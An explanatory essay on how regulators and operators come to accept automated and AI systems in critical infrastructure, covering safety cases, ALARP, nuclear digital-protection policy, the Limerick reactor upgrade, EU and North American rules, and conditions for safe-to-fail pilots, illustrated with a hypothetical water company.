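# How Regulators Come to Accept Automation in Critical Infrastructure, and What Safe-to-Fail Pilots Contribute

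## Why automation of essential services is accepted slowly

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would quickly harm a society, such as power, water, transport and communications. Governments differ on which systems qualify. *The Human Factor* (Weir, Loureiro-Koechlin and colleagues, 2025) notes that Britain's official list has thirteen sectors, including food, finance and space, but covers only the parts of each sector whose loss would badly damage essential services or national security. The WannaCry ransomware attack on the National Health Service counted as an infrastructure incident, while a cyberattack on one school would not.

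The companies and public bodies that operate critical infrastructure have relied on automatic equipment for generations. Relays disconnect a damaged power line faster than any person could, and float switches start pumps with nobody on site. Newer automation, especially software that learns from data, has been accepted more slowly because a wrong automatic action can cut off a service that people cannot do without. Before using such software widely, an operator generally has to satisfy itself and at least one regulator that the risk is acceptable. One way to gather the evidence is a pilot, a use of the new system that is limited in scope and time. A pilot is safe-to-fail if it is designed so that any failure will be small, noticed, reversible and instructive.

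### Operational technology and office IT

Most of the difficulty involves operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. A pump controller is OT, while the laptop an engineer uses to record the pump's maintenance is office IT. The two are increasingly alike because OT now uses ordinary network hardware and operating systems, but they work under different constraints.

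The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the lifetime of office equipment at three to five years and that of OT at ten to fifteen, sometimes longer. An office administrator can restart a faulty server, but a control engineer usually cannot do the same with a control system, because the process is continuous and outages must be planned days or weeks ahead. Many OT systems must also respond within a fixed time, and a delay that nobody would notice in e-mail can disrupt a physical process. Both the vendor and the operator need to test software updates. Some sites are remote and hard to reach. Errors can injure people, cause pollution or break machinery, which is why NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable.

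Contracts also slow automation. Many Australian operators are still tied to long-standing engineering agreements that did not consider cyber security, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. Part of the delay therefore comes from the replacement cycle rather than from regulators.

Engineers have long made equipment fail-safe, so that a fault puts it into a harmless state. A faulty railway signal, for example, shows red. Water and power supplies have no harmless off state, because interrupting them causes harm. These services need resilience, the ability to keep running through a disturbance and recover quickly afterwards. This requires a fallback, an older automatic or manual way of running the equipment that is kept ready for use.

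### Fixed rules, learned models and agents

Fixed-rule automation follows instructions that an engineer wrote, such as starting a pump when the tank level drops below a set mark. Anyone qualified can read the rule, test it on either side of the mark and predict what it will do next year. In machine learning, a program adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs fit past data. The model's behaviour depends on many numbers, so an inspector has no written rule to check. The model can also drift, meaning that it loses accuracy as the plant or its surroundings no longer match the training data. An AI agent goes further by carrying out actions, often using a large language model (the kind behind chatbots) to choose each one.

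Nine security agencies from seven countries drew practical consequences from these differences in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Predictive machine-learning models typically work close to the equipment, for instance spotting early signs of a fault, while language models mostly stay on business networks. The agencies wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), because they can fabricate plausible answers. They also warned that AI decisions can be hard to trace in an audit and that AI systems may miss the strict timing OT requires. Language models have improved a great deal in the year since, but this reduces the concern about fabrication more than the concerns about audits and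 timing.

### An example: 200 pumping stations

A hypothetical water company has 200 remote pumping stations. Each station has a local controller that runs the pumps by fixed rules, and a remote connection that lets control-room staff monitor the station and change its settings. An intruder on that connection could change the settings too. The company is considering software that monitors the traffic and cuts the station's remote connection when the traffic looks like an attack, without waiting for anyone's approval. The station would then fall back to local control. If the pumps stop, stored water covers several hours of demand, which gives a crew some time to drive out.

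Official advice supports the idea up to a point. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), written with partner agencies abroad, advises operators to build the ability to isolate vital operational technology from all other networks while keeping the service running. The agencies suggest doing this in steps, from switching off remote workers' access to complete isolation, with the trigger for each step fixed in advance. They also warn that isolation forces staff back onto manual processes and gives outsiders less visibility into the system. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, allows for exceptions: some data flows may have to stay open because losing them could create unsafe conditions. In both documents, isolation is a plan that an organisation prepares and rehearses. The water company would go further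 by letting software trigger the isolation, which is the contested step.

### False actions and missed events

The software can make two kinds of error. A false action is an automatic intervention when nothing is wrong, such as disconnecting a station because a contractor's new laptop produced unfamiliar traffic. A missed event is a real fault or attack that the software does not respond to.

Reducing false alarms usually means missing more intruders. In effect, the software scores each stretch of traffic for suspiciousness and acts when the score exceeds a threshold, but harmless traffic sometimes scores high and a careful intruder's traffic sometimes scores low. Raising the threshold means that fewer contractors set off the software but more intruders get through, and lowering it does the reverse. Better information, such as data from a second sensor that fails for different reasons, can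 reduce both errors at once, but someone still has to choose a threshold.

Power engineers know this trade-off well. They call a relay's readiness to act on every real fault "dependability" and its restraint at all other times "security". SEL, a manufacturer of protective relays, states in one paper that nobody can maximize both. Another SEL paper describes how utilities swing between them. After a relay fails to trip, engineers make it more sensitive. Several years may pass before the relay disconnects something it should have left alone. The engineers then tend to undo the earlier change, which starts the cycle again. Each correction responds to the most recent error, regardless of how often either kind actually occurs.

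In the British power cut of 9 August 2019, protection equipment acted falsely on a large scale. Small generators on local networks carry "loss of mains" protection, which should shut them down safely when their part of the network is cut off from the rest. The *Networks* article *What can we learn from August 9th?* explains that certain disturbances elsewhere on the transmission system can also trigger it. That afternoon, lightning struck a transmission line. The line's protection correctly cleared the fault in under a tenth of a second, and at the same moment about 150 megawatts of small generation disconnected, according to National Grid ESO, then the operator of the British grid. This loss was minor compared with the 737 megawatts that one offshore wind farm lost immediately afterwards, but Ofgem's *Investigation into 9 August 2019 power outage* counted local losses of generation among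 the causes that together disrupted supply to more than one million consumers.

Slowness can also keep flawed old automation in service. Engineers had known about the oversensitive protection, and a programme to correct it already existed. The Regulatory Assistance Project, an energy-policy organisation, found it remarkable that nobody had acted more urgently.

The balance is harder to strike when attacks are rare, because even a good detector may then produce more false alarms than true ones. CISA and its partners therefore ask operators to compare the expected false positives with the base rate of true ones, and they note that false alarms distract staff and can lead to further human error.

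### Who decides, and what they stand to lose

No single body decides whether the water company can automate. A safety regulator considers whether people could be harmed. An economic regulator, which oversees a monopoly's prices and service, may also investigate failures. After the 2019 power cut, Ofgem examined whether the companies involved had complied with their licences. Cyber authorities often only advise, and the nine agencies' guidance on AI in OT is voluntary. Insurers influence the decision through the price and terms of cover, and NIST says that one benefit of a good OT security programme is help with insurance. The operator first decides whether to seek approval at all. In practice, its staff decide how far to trust the software, since they will have to drive out to a disconnected station at night.

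A regulator can err by permitting something harmful or by holding back something that would have helped. When an approved system causes harm, there are known victims, an inquiry, and an official who signed the approval. The harm from withholding approval is hard to see. A household that loses its water in an attack, for example, will seldom learn that software awaiting approval might have prevented the loss.

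John Fingleton, an economist whom the British prime minister had asked to review nuclear regulation, wrote in his covering letter to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that the system "punishes failure but cannot reward success", and that in his experience the same is true of other sectors (Fingleton, 2025). He also described procedure as a form of protection, because people can excuse a poor outcome if everyone followed an excellent process.

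The review is equally critical of operators. Many are close to monopolies, with weak financial reasons to cut costs, and they rarely challenge a regulator for fear of delay or a damaged reputation. Fingleton found the sector slow to adopt digital control, artificial intelligence and autonomous robots, and in places resistant to them. One operator told his taskforce that it had rejected modular manufacturing, which could have saved a lot of time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like it. The regulator said it had never been asked. When the cost of delay is recorded, it can be high. At Winfrith, a reactor site being decommissioned, a change of regulators led to the withdrawal of an approved plan for removing asbestos. The work was eventually done in the same way, after a delay of twelve months and at an added cost of about £8.5 million.

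It is fair to question this account, because the taskforce's brief was to speed up delivery and the review does not cite the consultation responses behind its case studies. The responses were left uncited so that people could speak openly, but this means outsiders cannot tell how typical the modular-manufacturing case is. The claim about incentives has firmer support in the law. *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government's reply to the review, concedes that the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the safety regulator, cannot currently consider the wider social benefits of nuclear power in its decisions. A regulator that cannot weigh those benefits will tend to be cautious, whatever the temperament of its staff. The government promised legislation to change this, with the whole package of reforms due by the end of 2027.

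### The case for caution

Slow acceptance may also be justified. Fingleton himself credits the British nuclear sector with an excellent safety record under expert, independent regulators, and anyone who wants less caution has to say how much of that record resulted from it.

The argument for caution is that some losses are irreversible. A company that waits two years for useful software loses two years of benefit but still gets the rest. A contaminated reservoir or a wrecked turbine hall is harder to recover from, and deaths cannot be reversed. If an operator can recover from a delay but not from a failure, it makes sense to guard more heavily against the failure. The regulator's seemingly defective incentives may therefore be a crude version of the right policy.

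Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, add a reason specific to learned systems. Such systems cope with variation that resembles their training data, but an infrastructure crisis is often a combination of events that nobody has recorded before. Because every other sector depends on electricity and communications, an error can then spread far from where it began. It also becomes less clear whether the designer, operator or owner is responsible. Their argument is conceptual, without measured failure rates, and they do not reject automation. They accept fully automatic control for jobs such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds, where people are too slow, but want human approval for high-consequence decisions such as restoring service. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may gradually lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

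However, the risk of irreversible harm can also be a reason to automate sooner, when waiting is itself dangerous. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, state-sponsored intruders routinely target infrastructure networks, sometimes to prepare for disruption in a future conflict. A company that cannot isolate its stations quickly remains exposed for as long as it waits. Some failures of the new software can also be repaired. If it wrongly disconnects one pumping station, the local controller keeps the station running until someone restores the link, and if the controller fails, the tanks hold several hours of water.

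The same mistake at all 200 stations in one night would be far more serious, because the company does not have 200 crews. One faulty software update could cause it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, a single flaw that disables several supposedly independent systems at once. A small trial can easily miss this kind of flaw. The Australian Signals Directorate cautions that a test that isolates only some of an operator's vital systems may not reveal all their dependencies.

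## How a regulator decides whether to allow a new automated system

Not every automated system needs approval before use. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026) sets out good practice for British energy companies but does not require separate approval for AI. Ofgem considers its existing rules adequate, though it accepts that AI systems cannot be fully tested or explained. A company that installs an AI system must still meet the ordinary conditions of its licence.

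An operator that does need permission can comply with a fixed rule, argue that its system is safe enough, or ask for an exemption. These routes differ in who has to prove what and who is responsible for a failure. The operator may also need an economic regulator's approval to charge customers for the cost.

### Routes to permission

Prescriptive regulation specifies the equipment or procedure an operator must use. A rule might say that every remote pumping station must have a manual switch that disconnects it from the network. The operator has to prove only that the switch is there and works, which an inspector can check in a few minutes. The regulator had to answer the harder question, whether such a switch makes the station safe enough, when it wrote the rule. If an intruder gets in anyway, an operator that complied has a good defence, and people question the rule instead. An operator without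 the switch can face a penalty even if nothing has gone wrong. But a rule about switches gives no guidance on software that decides when to use one.

Goal-setting regulation states the outcome and leaves the operator to show how it will achieve that outcome. Most British law on nuclear safety, security and environmental protection works this way, according to *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The operator carries the burden of proof throughout the plant's life. Inspectors judge its argument partly against established good practice, which ONR concedes is still emerging for AI. After a failure, the operator cannot defend itself by saying it followed a rule, and it remains legally accountable even if a contractor supplied the software. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which is stricter still, a defendant accused of not doing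 what was reasonably practicable must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

An exemption leaves a prescriptive rule in place but allows one operator to depart from it. The applicant has to show that its alternative is about as safe as compliance, or that the rule serves no purpose in its case. The licence for the first reactor at Limerick, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, contains several old exemptions from leak-testing rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), which amends that licence, retains the formal finding that the exemptions will not endanger life or property. The finding covers only one plant, so the next applicant has to make its own case. If the exempted equipment fails, investigators will examine the regulator's reasoning as well as the operator's.

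A monopoly needs separate permission to recover the cost of new software from its customers. Under the US Federal Power Act, a utility that wants higher rates must prove that the increase is just and reasonable. Regulators can refuse to let it charge customers for spending they judge imprudent, which leaves shareholders to pay. British energy and water regulators set allowances several years ahead based on companies' business plans, and companies and customers typically share any overspend. These decisions depend on evidence of value for money, so software that satisfies a safety regulator can still go unfunded.

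Security software fits this system badly because much of its cost recurs every year, while utilities traditionally earn a return on equipment they own. The UK government's *Reshaping cyber regulation in downstream gas and electricity* (2026), for example, cites an estimate that network-security rules would cost each large load controller (a company that remotely adjusts its customers' electricity use) a one-off £110,000 to £130,000, plus £180,000 to £210,000 a year. In 2023 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) began to let utilities treat some voluntary cyber security spending as an asset and earn a return on it, which removes part of the bias towards hardware.

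### Claims, arguments and evidence

Under goal-setting regulation, the operator usually presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A claim is a statement the operator wants accepted, such as "the software will not disconnect stations during ordinary maintenance". The evidence might be a log of six months' operation. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, in this case why the years to come will resemble those six months, which a critic could dispute even while accepting that the log is accurate.

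ONR and its partners drafted mock safety cases for AI in a regulatory sandbox that ended in March 2026. Each case had to support three claims, namely that the requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system meets them initially, and that it will meet them in the future. One proposed system would inspect radiographs of welds. One AI component would identify images with defects, and another would separate acceptable defects from those needing action. A radiographer would check only a sample of the decisions.

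Defining the requirements means putting numbers on them. The developers of the weld system chose a 90% probability of detecting a defect that needs action, demonstrated at 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard. They also have to decide how many false detections to tolerate, since a false detection causes needless rework and a missed defect could let radioactive material leak. ONR warns that if requirements are incomplete, a risk assessment has no reference point for what counts as a failure. The water company would have to state which kinds of attack its software must detect, how quickly it must detect them, how many false disconnections a year are acceptable, and how many stations the software may disconnect at once.

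To show that a system initially meets its requirements, developers need suitable test data, which can be scarce. Nuclear manufacturers make few bad welds, so developers have few examples of defects and may have to borrow images from other industries or create synthetic ones, then justify the substitution. Another proposed system would pick out particular items of radioactive waste for separate storage. It currently finds about 80% of them, whereas the existing manual process, which combines human inspection with gamma-ray checks, has made no sorting errors. A conventional gamma detector would check the items the software identified. As ONR describes it, this check would catch wrong identifications, but the safety case would still have to address items the software missed.

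The claim about future performance is where AI differs most from a relay. An upgrade can change the software's behaviour, and drift can erode its accuracy. ONR does not expect a full retest after every alteration, but it wants operators to have a method for deciding how much to retest. Operators need suppliers' cooperation for this, and suppliers may regard details of their models and training data as trade secrets. Both of ONR's examples used models that stop learning once trained, which avoided the further difficulty of a model that changes in use. If the water company's supplier updates the detection model every month, the company might not have that advantage, and it would need a contractual right to test each update before installing it.

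ONR found no fundamental reason its examples would be incompatible with existing regulation. This result is modest because the participants worked from limited information on mock cases, and a separate team of inspectors would judge any real application.

### As low as reasonably practicable

No safety case can show that a system has no risk, so the British test is whether the operator has reduced risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949, the courts have interpreted this to mean that an operator must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

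The word "grossly" makes the test stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a second sensor would cost £400,000 over its life and prevent harm valued at £250,000. It would fail an ordinary comparison because it costs 1.6 times the value of its benefit. Under ALARP, the operator would probably still have to install it, since a ratio of 1.6 is hard to call grossly disproportionate. If the sensor cost £10 million, or 40 times the benefit, the operator could decline. The law sets no fixed ratio, and regulators expect operators to go further where the initial risk is high.

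ALARP can count in favour of automation as well as against it. ONR expects an operator to compare AI with the alternatives over the whole life of the plant, including the risks of carrying on as before. A robot that may occasionally drop a container could still reduce overall risk if it keeps workers away from radiation. ONR also accepts a temporary increase in uncertainty from a new technology, provided the operator keeps the risk tolerable, for example with extra protection during early operation. The comparison needs data, however, and ONR acknowledges that there is often little real-world experience of AI.

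*Regulating digitisation of critical infrastructures*, a University of Bristol paper by Ola Michalec, Sveta Milyaeva and Awais Rashid, concludes that methods from safety engineering do not transfer directly to cyber security. It draws on interviews with 30 cyber security practitioners in 2020 and 2021 about Britain's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, which cover the security of essential services. Safety engineers rely on long records of equipment failure, while security staff have to anticipate what an adversary will do. The water company could measure how often its software disconnects a station by mistake, but it would have no comparable record of how often the software prevents a serious attack. It would therefore have to guess the benefit when weighing it against the measured cost in its ALARP calculation.

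### Ranking uses by autonomy and consequence

A regulator does not need the same proof for every use of AI. The British and American nuclear regulators and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) proposed a way to sort them in CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). Their four-box model ranks a use by how independently the AI acts and by how much its failure could affect safety or security. Applied to the water company, it might look like this:

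| | A person can check the output before anyone acts on it | The AI acts with little or no human checking |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Software alerts staff to odd traffic at one station | Software disconnects one station, which continues on local control |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Software proposes new settings for all 200 local controllers, and an engineer reviews them | Software can disconnect all 200 stations at once |

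Both entries in the right-hand column could describe the same program. Its place in the table depends on how many stations it is authorized to disconnect, and the company can limit that number without changing the detection model.

The two lower boxes differ in how much time people have to check the AI's output. An AI tool that helps design a safety system can make a dangerous mistake, but engineers have time to find it. When AI optimises the control and protection of a reactor, people may be unable to verify its output quickly enough, so either the AI must work properly or more robust equipment must contain its failure.

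In 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) advised using the simplest technology that will do the job and, where AI is worth having, surrounding it with conventional equipment that limits what it can do. They wrote that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance. Research that ONR published in April 2026 found no suitable method yet for assuring AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but concluded that AI combined with other technology could be used in a wide range of nuclear applications.

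The model helps sort uses but has no legal force, and a use accepted in one country may not be accepted in another. It can also mislead an operator who looks only at direct effects. The three regulators give the example of software that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. A turbine is not a reactor safety system, but poor maintenance could make it shut down more often, and each shutdown may require the systems that protect the reactor to operate. A use can also move to the right without any change to the software if the people meant to check its output come to trust it and stop checking.

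Adelard, a consultancy that carried out research for ONR, also considers whether anyone would detect a failure and whether the operator could recover from it. Control-room staff would see a wrongly disconnected pumping station within minutes and could reconnect it, but a subtly wrong controller setting might go unnoticed for months.

### Digital protection in American reactors

The longest-running dispute about automation in critical infrastructure is about software far simpler than AI. A reactor protection system monitors conditions such as pressure and water level. When they cross set limits, it shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling. Most American plants still do this with analogue equipment from the last century.

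Protection systems rely on redundancy. A system might have four channels that monitor the same pressure, with a shutdown whenever at least two of them call for it. It misses a real emergency only if three or more channels fail together. If each fails independently once in 1,000 demands, the chance of that is about four in a billion. But if all four run the same program, and there is one chance in 100,000 that it contains an error which this emergency will expose, the shared error is about 2,500 times more likely to defeat the system than the independent failures are. Adding a fifth identical channel would not help.

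This is the common-cause failure that worries the water company, and it is why digital equipment troubled the NRC more than analogue equipment had. According to NRC guidance, engineers could usually assume that a common failure of analogue channels would come from a slow process such as corrosion or wear. A software error can disable every channel at once. It can also cause a false action, and NRC reviewers have to consider both effects.

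The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022) traces concern about such failures to the mid-1960s and the first applications for digital protection systems to the 1970s. By 1992 the agency's staff had drafted a position, reproduced by the National Academies, that software design errors were credible common-cause failures and that applicants must address them. The commissioners, who set the agency's policy, approved a revised version in 1993.

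The policy, set out in NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087*, required the applicant to analyse each possible common failure against every event in the plant's accident analysis. If a common failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a "diverse" backup, one unlikely to share the same flaw, to perform that function or a substitute for it. The control room also needed independent displays and manual controls. The commissioners relaxed parts of their staff's proposal. They allowed the backup to be of lower grade than the main safety system if its quality was sufficient, and they turned detailed demands, such as hardwired controls, into general guidance.

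The policy's drawback was that it required a diverse backup even when a failure was unlikely or harmless. In 2022 the staff reported that the policy had worked but did not allow arguments based on risk. They proposed letting applicants show that a particular common-cause failure posed too little risk to justify a second system.

The applicant can make such an argument without knowing how often the software will fail, by assuming a pessimistic failure rate and checking whether the resulting risk is still tolerable. Suppose that an event needing the software occurs once a century, that the software fails in one case in 1,000, and that the remaining equipment then fails to prevent core damage in one case in 100. The added risk is one in ten million per year, well below the one in a million per year that NRC guidance treats as very small. The staff would not accept a claim that careful programming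 had made the software failure itself improbable, because there was too little experience to put a number on that.

The commissioners approved the change in May 2023 with edits, one of which went further than the staff had wanted. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, had asked for a risk-based alternative to the independent manual controls, and the staff had called this impractical. NRC's *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2023) nevertheless lets an applicant propose a different approach if the plant has "a commensurate level of safety". The applicant still has to prove this, and a diverse backup remains compulsory where a common failure poses a significant risk that other measures do not adequately address.

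#### The Limerick upgrade

*Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024), from Idaho National Laboratory, describes an industry that was reluctant to upgrade its most critical systems, even after the NRC had introduced a streamlined review, because of the perceived regulatory and financial risks of going first. Limerick went first with the help of a cost-shared award of $50 million from the US Department of Energy, as Himmelstein (2022) reported in *First digital safety system upgrade for the US nuclear power sector*. The plant sells its power in a competitive market, so its owner could not ask a regulator to let it pass the cost on to captive customers.

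Constellation, which owns the Limerick nuclear plant, applied in September 2022 to replace several analogue safety systems with a single digital one. It sent 30 supplementary letters, one of which replaced the entire application because the original had mistakenly included confidential material in its public sections. NRC staff visited the supplier, Westinghouse, four times in 2025 to inspect its work. The NRC approved the application on 2 January 2026, three years and three months after it was submitted. According to NRC (2026), Limerick is the first operating American plant to get permission for this kind of retrofit.

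The design still includes a diverse backup, a protection system that is separate from the new safety system and runs on the plant's ordinary control platform (Schumacher, 2024, *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project*). The revised policy may help later applicants avoid this duplication, but the Limerick project does not show that they can.

The upgrade also provides no evidence yet of how the system performs in service. Constellation (2026) put the cost at $167 million and planned to install the equipment in phases during refuelling shutdowns. In 2023 the company decided to start with the second reactor, according to a Constellation letter. Before the first reactor restarts with its new system, the company must finish testing critical components against earthquakes, environmental conditions and electromagnetic interference. The latest public filing on the project,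 Constellation's *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply Risk Informed Completion Time* (2026), dates from July and treats installation as still to come.

According to that filing, Limerick had permission to use current risk to calculate how long certain safety equipment could remain out of service. For parts of the digital system, the operator, Constellation, went back to fixed time limits because the new configuration was complex and its risk model was not ready. Constellation is now asking to restore the flexible limits.

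### Europe's AI law and North America's grid standards

The nuclear regulators assess how a new component affects a plant, whereas the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the AI product itself. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to be a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The main obligations then fall on the provider, usually the supplier, which must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and security. For infrastructure uses, the provider checks its own compliance, without an outside certifier. It must report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and authorities can impose fines.

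The water company's software might be exempt from these duties. The Act's preamble gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of safety components, but excludes components used solely for cyber security. Yet a mistaken disconnection by security software could affect a pumping station as much as a faulty pressure reading. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for high-risk infrastructure uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a supplier should check the consolidated law before relying on either date.

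North America's electricity industry helps write its own security rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts standards with technical experts from the industry, and industry members vote on them. In the United States, a standard becomes mandatory when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it. FERC can reject a draft or order NERC to address a subject in a standard, but it cannot write the standard itself. Utilities must then prove compliance to auditors, and penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

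This procedure gives drafters detailed knowledge of the equipment, but it is slow. In January 2023 FERC told NERC to require monitoring of traffic inside important grid networks, so that utilities could notice an intruder who had already passed the outer defences. NERC submitted a standard in June 2024. FERC approved it a year later, ordered NERC to widen its scope, and gave utilities several more years to comply. The standard requires utilities to detect and evaluate unusual activity but not to have software respond on its own, so a utility that wanted automatic disconnection would still have to make and justify that decision itself.

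### Whether goal-setting rules suit innovation better

ONR says its sandbox confirmed that goal-setting regulation can accommodate emerging technologies such as AI better than rules-based regimes, where laws and standards need time to mature. The American record gives this some support, because the NRC took thirty years to let applicants argue that a diverse backup was unnecessary, while a British operator could in principle have argued this at any time. A review for Britain's Environment Agency also found that the agency's principles for regulating radioactive substances could generally accommodate AI with at most minor clarification.

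The sandbox is weak evidence for the comparison because ONR was assessing a regulatory regime it runs itself, the participants discussed only two narrow kinds of application, and nobody put the same proposals through a prescriptive regime. Even where British law does not forbid a system, operators may not be using it. ONR notes that there are few examples anywhere of AI in operational nuclear use, particularly in support of safety.

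The Limerick case does not settle the matter either. The 1993 policy was partly goal-setting, since it let applicants choose their diverse backup, and fear of being first held the industry back even after the NRC had improved its procedures. Goal-setting can make that fear worse, because an operator with no rule to consult has to guess what an inspector will accept, and the first applicant bears the expense of finding out. The British nuclear operator that, in Fingleton's account, rejected modular manufacturing without asking the regulator was working under a goal-setting regime. Research for ONR in 2021 found that the regulator's safety principles were sound, but that the guidance beneath them needed interpretation before anyone could apply it meaningfully to AI.

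Operators may treat a regulator's goals as rules. The government's Cyber Assessment Framework describes the outcomes of good security under the NIS Regulations and is meant to discourage box-ticking. The University of Bristol researchers found that people sometimes used it as a checklist of exactly what compliance required. Their interviewees justified this by saying that operators had a poor understanding of industrial equipment and its security risks. The interviews are five years old and the sample was small, but the explanation is plausible, because an organisation that does not know what is connected to its network cannot make a sound argument about the risk. The researchers concluded that outcome-based regulation is more likely to succeed once a sector has agreed on a set of basic improvements and made them.

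The UK's NIS Regulations generally apply to electricity distributors and suppliers with more than 250,000 customers and to generating groups with at least two gigawatts of capacity, which leaves out many smaller companies. In December 2025 attackers targeted about 30 wind, solar and other energy sites in Poland. They failed to interrupt supplies, and the UK government judged that basic precautions could have prevented most of the intrusions. In March 2026 the government proposed baseline security requirements for every company that holds an Ofgem licence, while keeping the more demanding NIS regime for the most critical operators.

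A similar division would suit the water company. A fixed rule could require every station to run safely without its remote connection and to pass regular tests, because engineers already know how to do this and an inspector can easily check it. No one yet knows enough to write an equally precise rule for when software should cut the connection, so the company would have to make its own case for that decision, with evidence from its own stations.

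## What makes a pilot safe to fail

Running the software without letting it act would show when it would have cut a connection, but not how the stations and their staff would cope afterwards. To learn that, the water company has to let the software act on real stations. It will sometimes be wrong, and a regulator will want to know what happens when it is. The idea of a safe failure comes from ecology, and its meaning changed as city planners and managers adopted it.

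### From ecosystems to experiments

William Clark coined the contrast between "fail-safe" and "safe-fail" in 1974 at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. *Fail-Safe vs. Safe-Fail Catastrophes* (Jones, Holling and Peterman, 1975) developed it into a theory of management. Under a fail-safe policy, in the paper's sense, managers try to prevent every failure and often behave as if the chance of one were zero. Under a safe-fail policy, they expect failures and try to limit the harm. Engineers use "fail-safe" differently, for things like a railway signal that shows red when it breaks. That signal also fits the paper's idea of safe-fail, because its designers expected it to break.

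Jones and colleagues argued that preventing small failures can make the eventual failure worse. They used a simple equation for a system that withstands growing stress up to a threshold and then collapses. If *w* is the stress the system can withstand and *h* measures the size of the collapse, the equation gives *w* = 2*h*³. A manager who makes the system withstand eight times as much stress therefore doubles the size of the collapse. They saw a similar pattern in the forests of New Brunswick, where managers had controlled an insect, the spruce budworm, for over 25 years. The managers knew that if the control stopped working, the outbreak would be much worse than the original one.

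The equation illustrates the argument but gives it limited support. As the threshold rises, collapses become so rare that the average loss eventually falls, unless the loss from a collapse increases extremely steeply with its size. Jones and colleagues acknowledged this but did not accept average loss as the best measure.

Jones and colleagues' point about learning matters more for pilots. Technology had advanced by trial and error, but some errors had become too damaging to make. Nobody could propose a trial nuclear plant to learn from its failure. Managers can learn from a collapse where the threshold lies and so avoid the next one, but that knowledge is of little use if they cannot restore the system. Jones and colleagues suggested that small, periodic disasters might keep a poorly understood system flexible, and that fail-safe design should be reserved for its well-understood parts.

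In *From fail-safe to safe-to-fail*, Ahern (2011) applied the idea from ecology to cities. Ecologists had mostly studied systems that nobody designed, but city planners can decide in advance how infrastructure will fail. Ahern wanted them to contain and minimise failure, for example by draining stormwater through many small local systems instead of one central one. He also suggested treating plans as hypotheses and piloting new designs as safe-to-fail experiments, so his essay uses the phrase for both infrastructure and experiments.

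*The Infrastructure Trolley Problem* (Kim et al., 2019) defines safe-to-fail as a way of developing infrastructure that takes the consequences of failure into account from the start. It also notes that nobody had given specific guidance on how to apply the idea. A planner who applies it has to choose what will fail. One example in *Leveraging SETS resilience capabilities for safe-to-fail infrastructure under climate change* (Kim, Carvalhaes et al., 2022) is a lowered, reinforced stretch of road that stops carrying traffic during a severe storm and carries floodwater to wetlands instead. A Dutch project based on the same principle diverts the Maas River into a 1,300-acre catchment zone, and it saved the surrounding area from destruction in July 2021, according to *“Safe-to-Fail” Infrastructure* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021).

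Management writers had already applied the phrase "safe to fail" to experiments. Snowden and Boone (2007), in *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making*, distinguished complicated problems, which experts can solve by analysis, from complex ones, in which people understand causes only in retrospect. For complex problems, they advised leaders to run experiments that are safe to fail and respond to what emerges. Such an experiment has to be low-risk even if the problem is not. Snowden added practical rules in The Cynefin Co's *Safe-fail probes* (2007). The experiments should be small and give fast feedback, and managers must be able to observe the results so that they can expand what works and stop what does not.

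The phrase had thus come to describe experiments as well as systems. A city's drainage is safe to fail if the city survives the flood, whereas an experiment is safe to fail if everyone affected could cope with its failure, even in a fragile system. A pilot at ten pumping stations could therefore be safe to fail even if running the same software at all 200 would not be.

Some of the management advice does not carry over to essential services. *Safe to fail probes*, a guide on the wiki for Snowden's methods, recommends running many contradictory experiments at once and warns that if none of them fails, the organisers are being too cautious. A water company cannot aim to interrupt some customers' supply, but it can expect the software to make mistakes and arrange for the water to keep flowing when they happen.

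### Five conditions for a pilot

These ideas suggest five conditions for a pilot on an essential service. A failure must have bounded consequences, staff must notice it quickly, and they must be able to reverse it in the time available. The fallback must not share the new system's flaws, and the operator must learn something from a failure.

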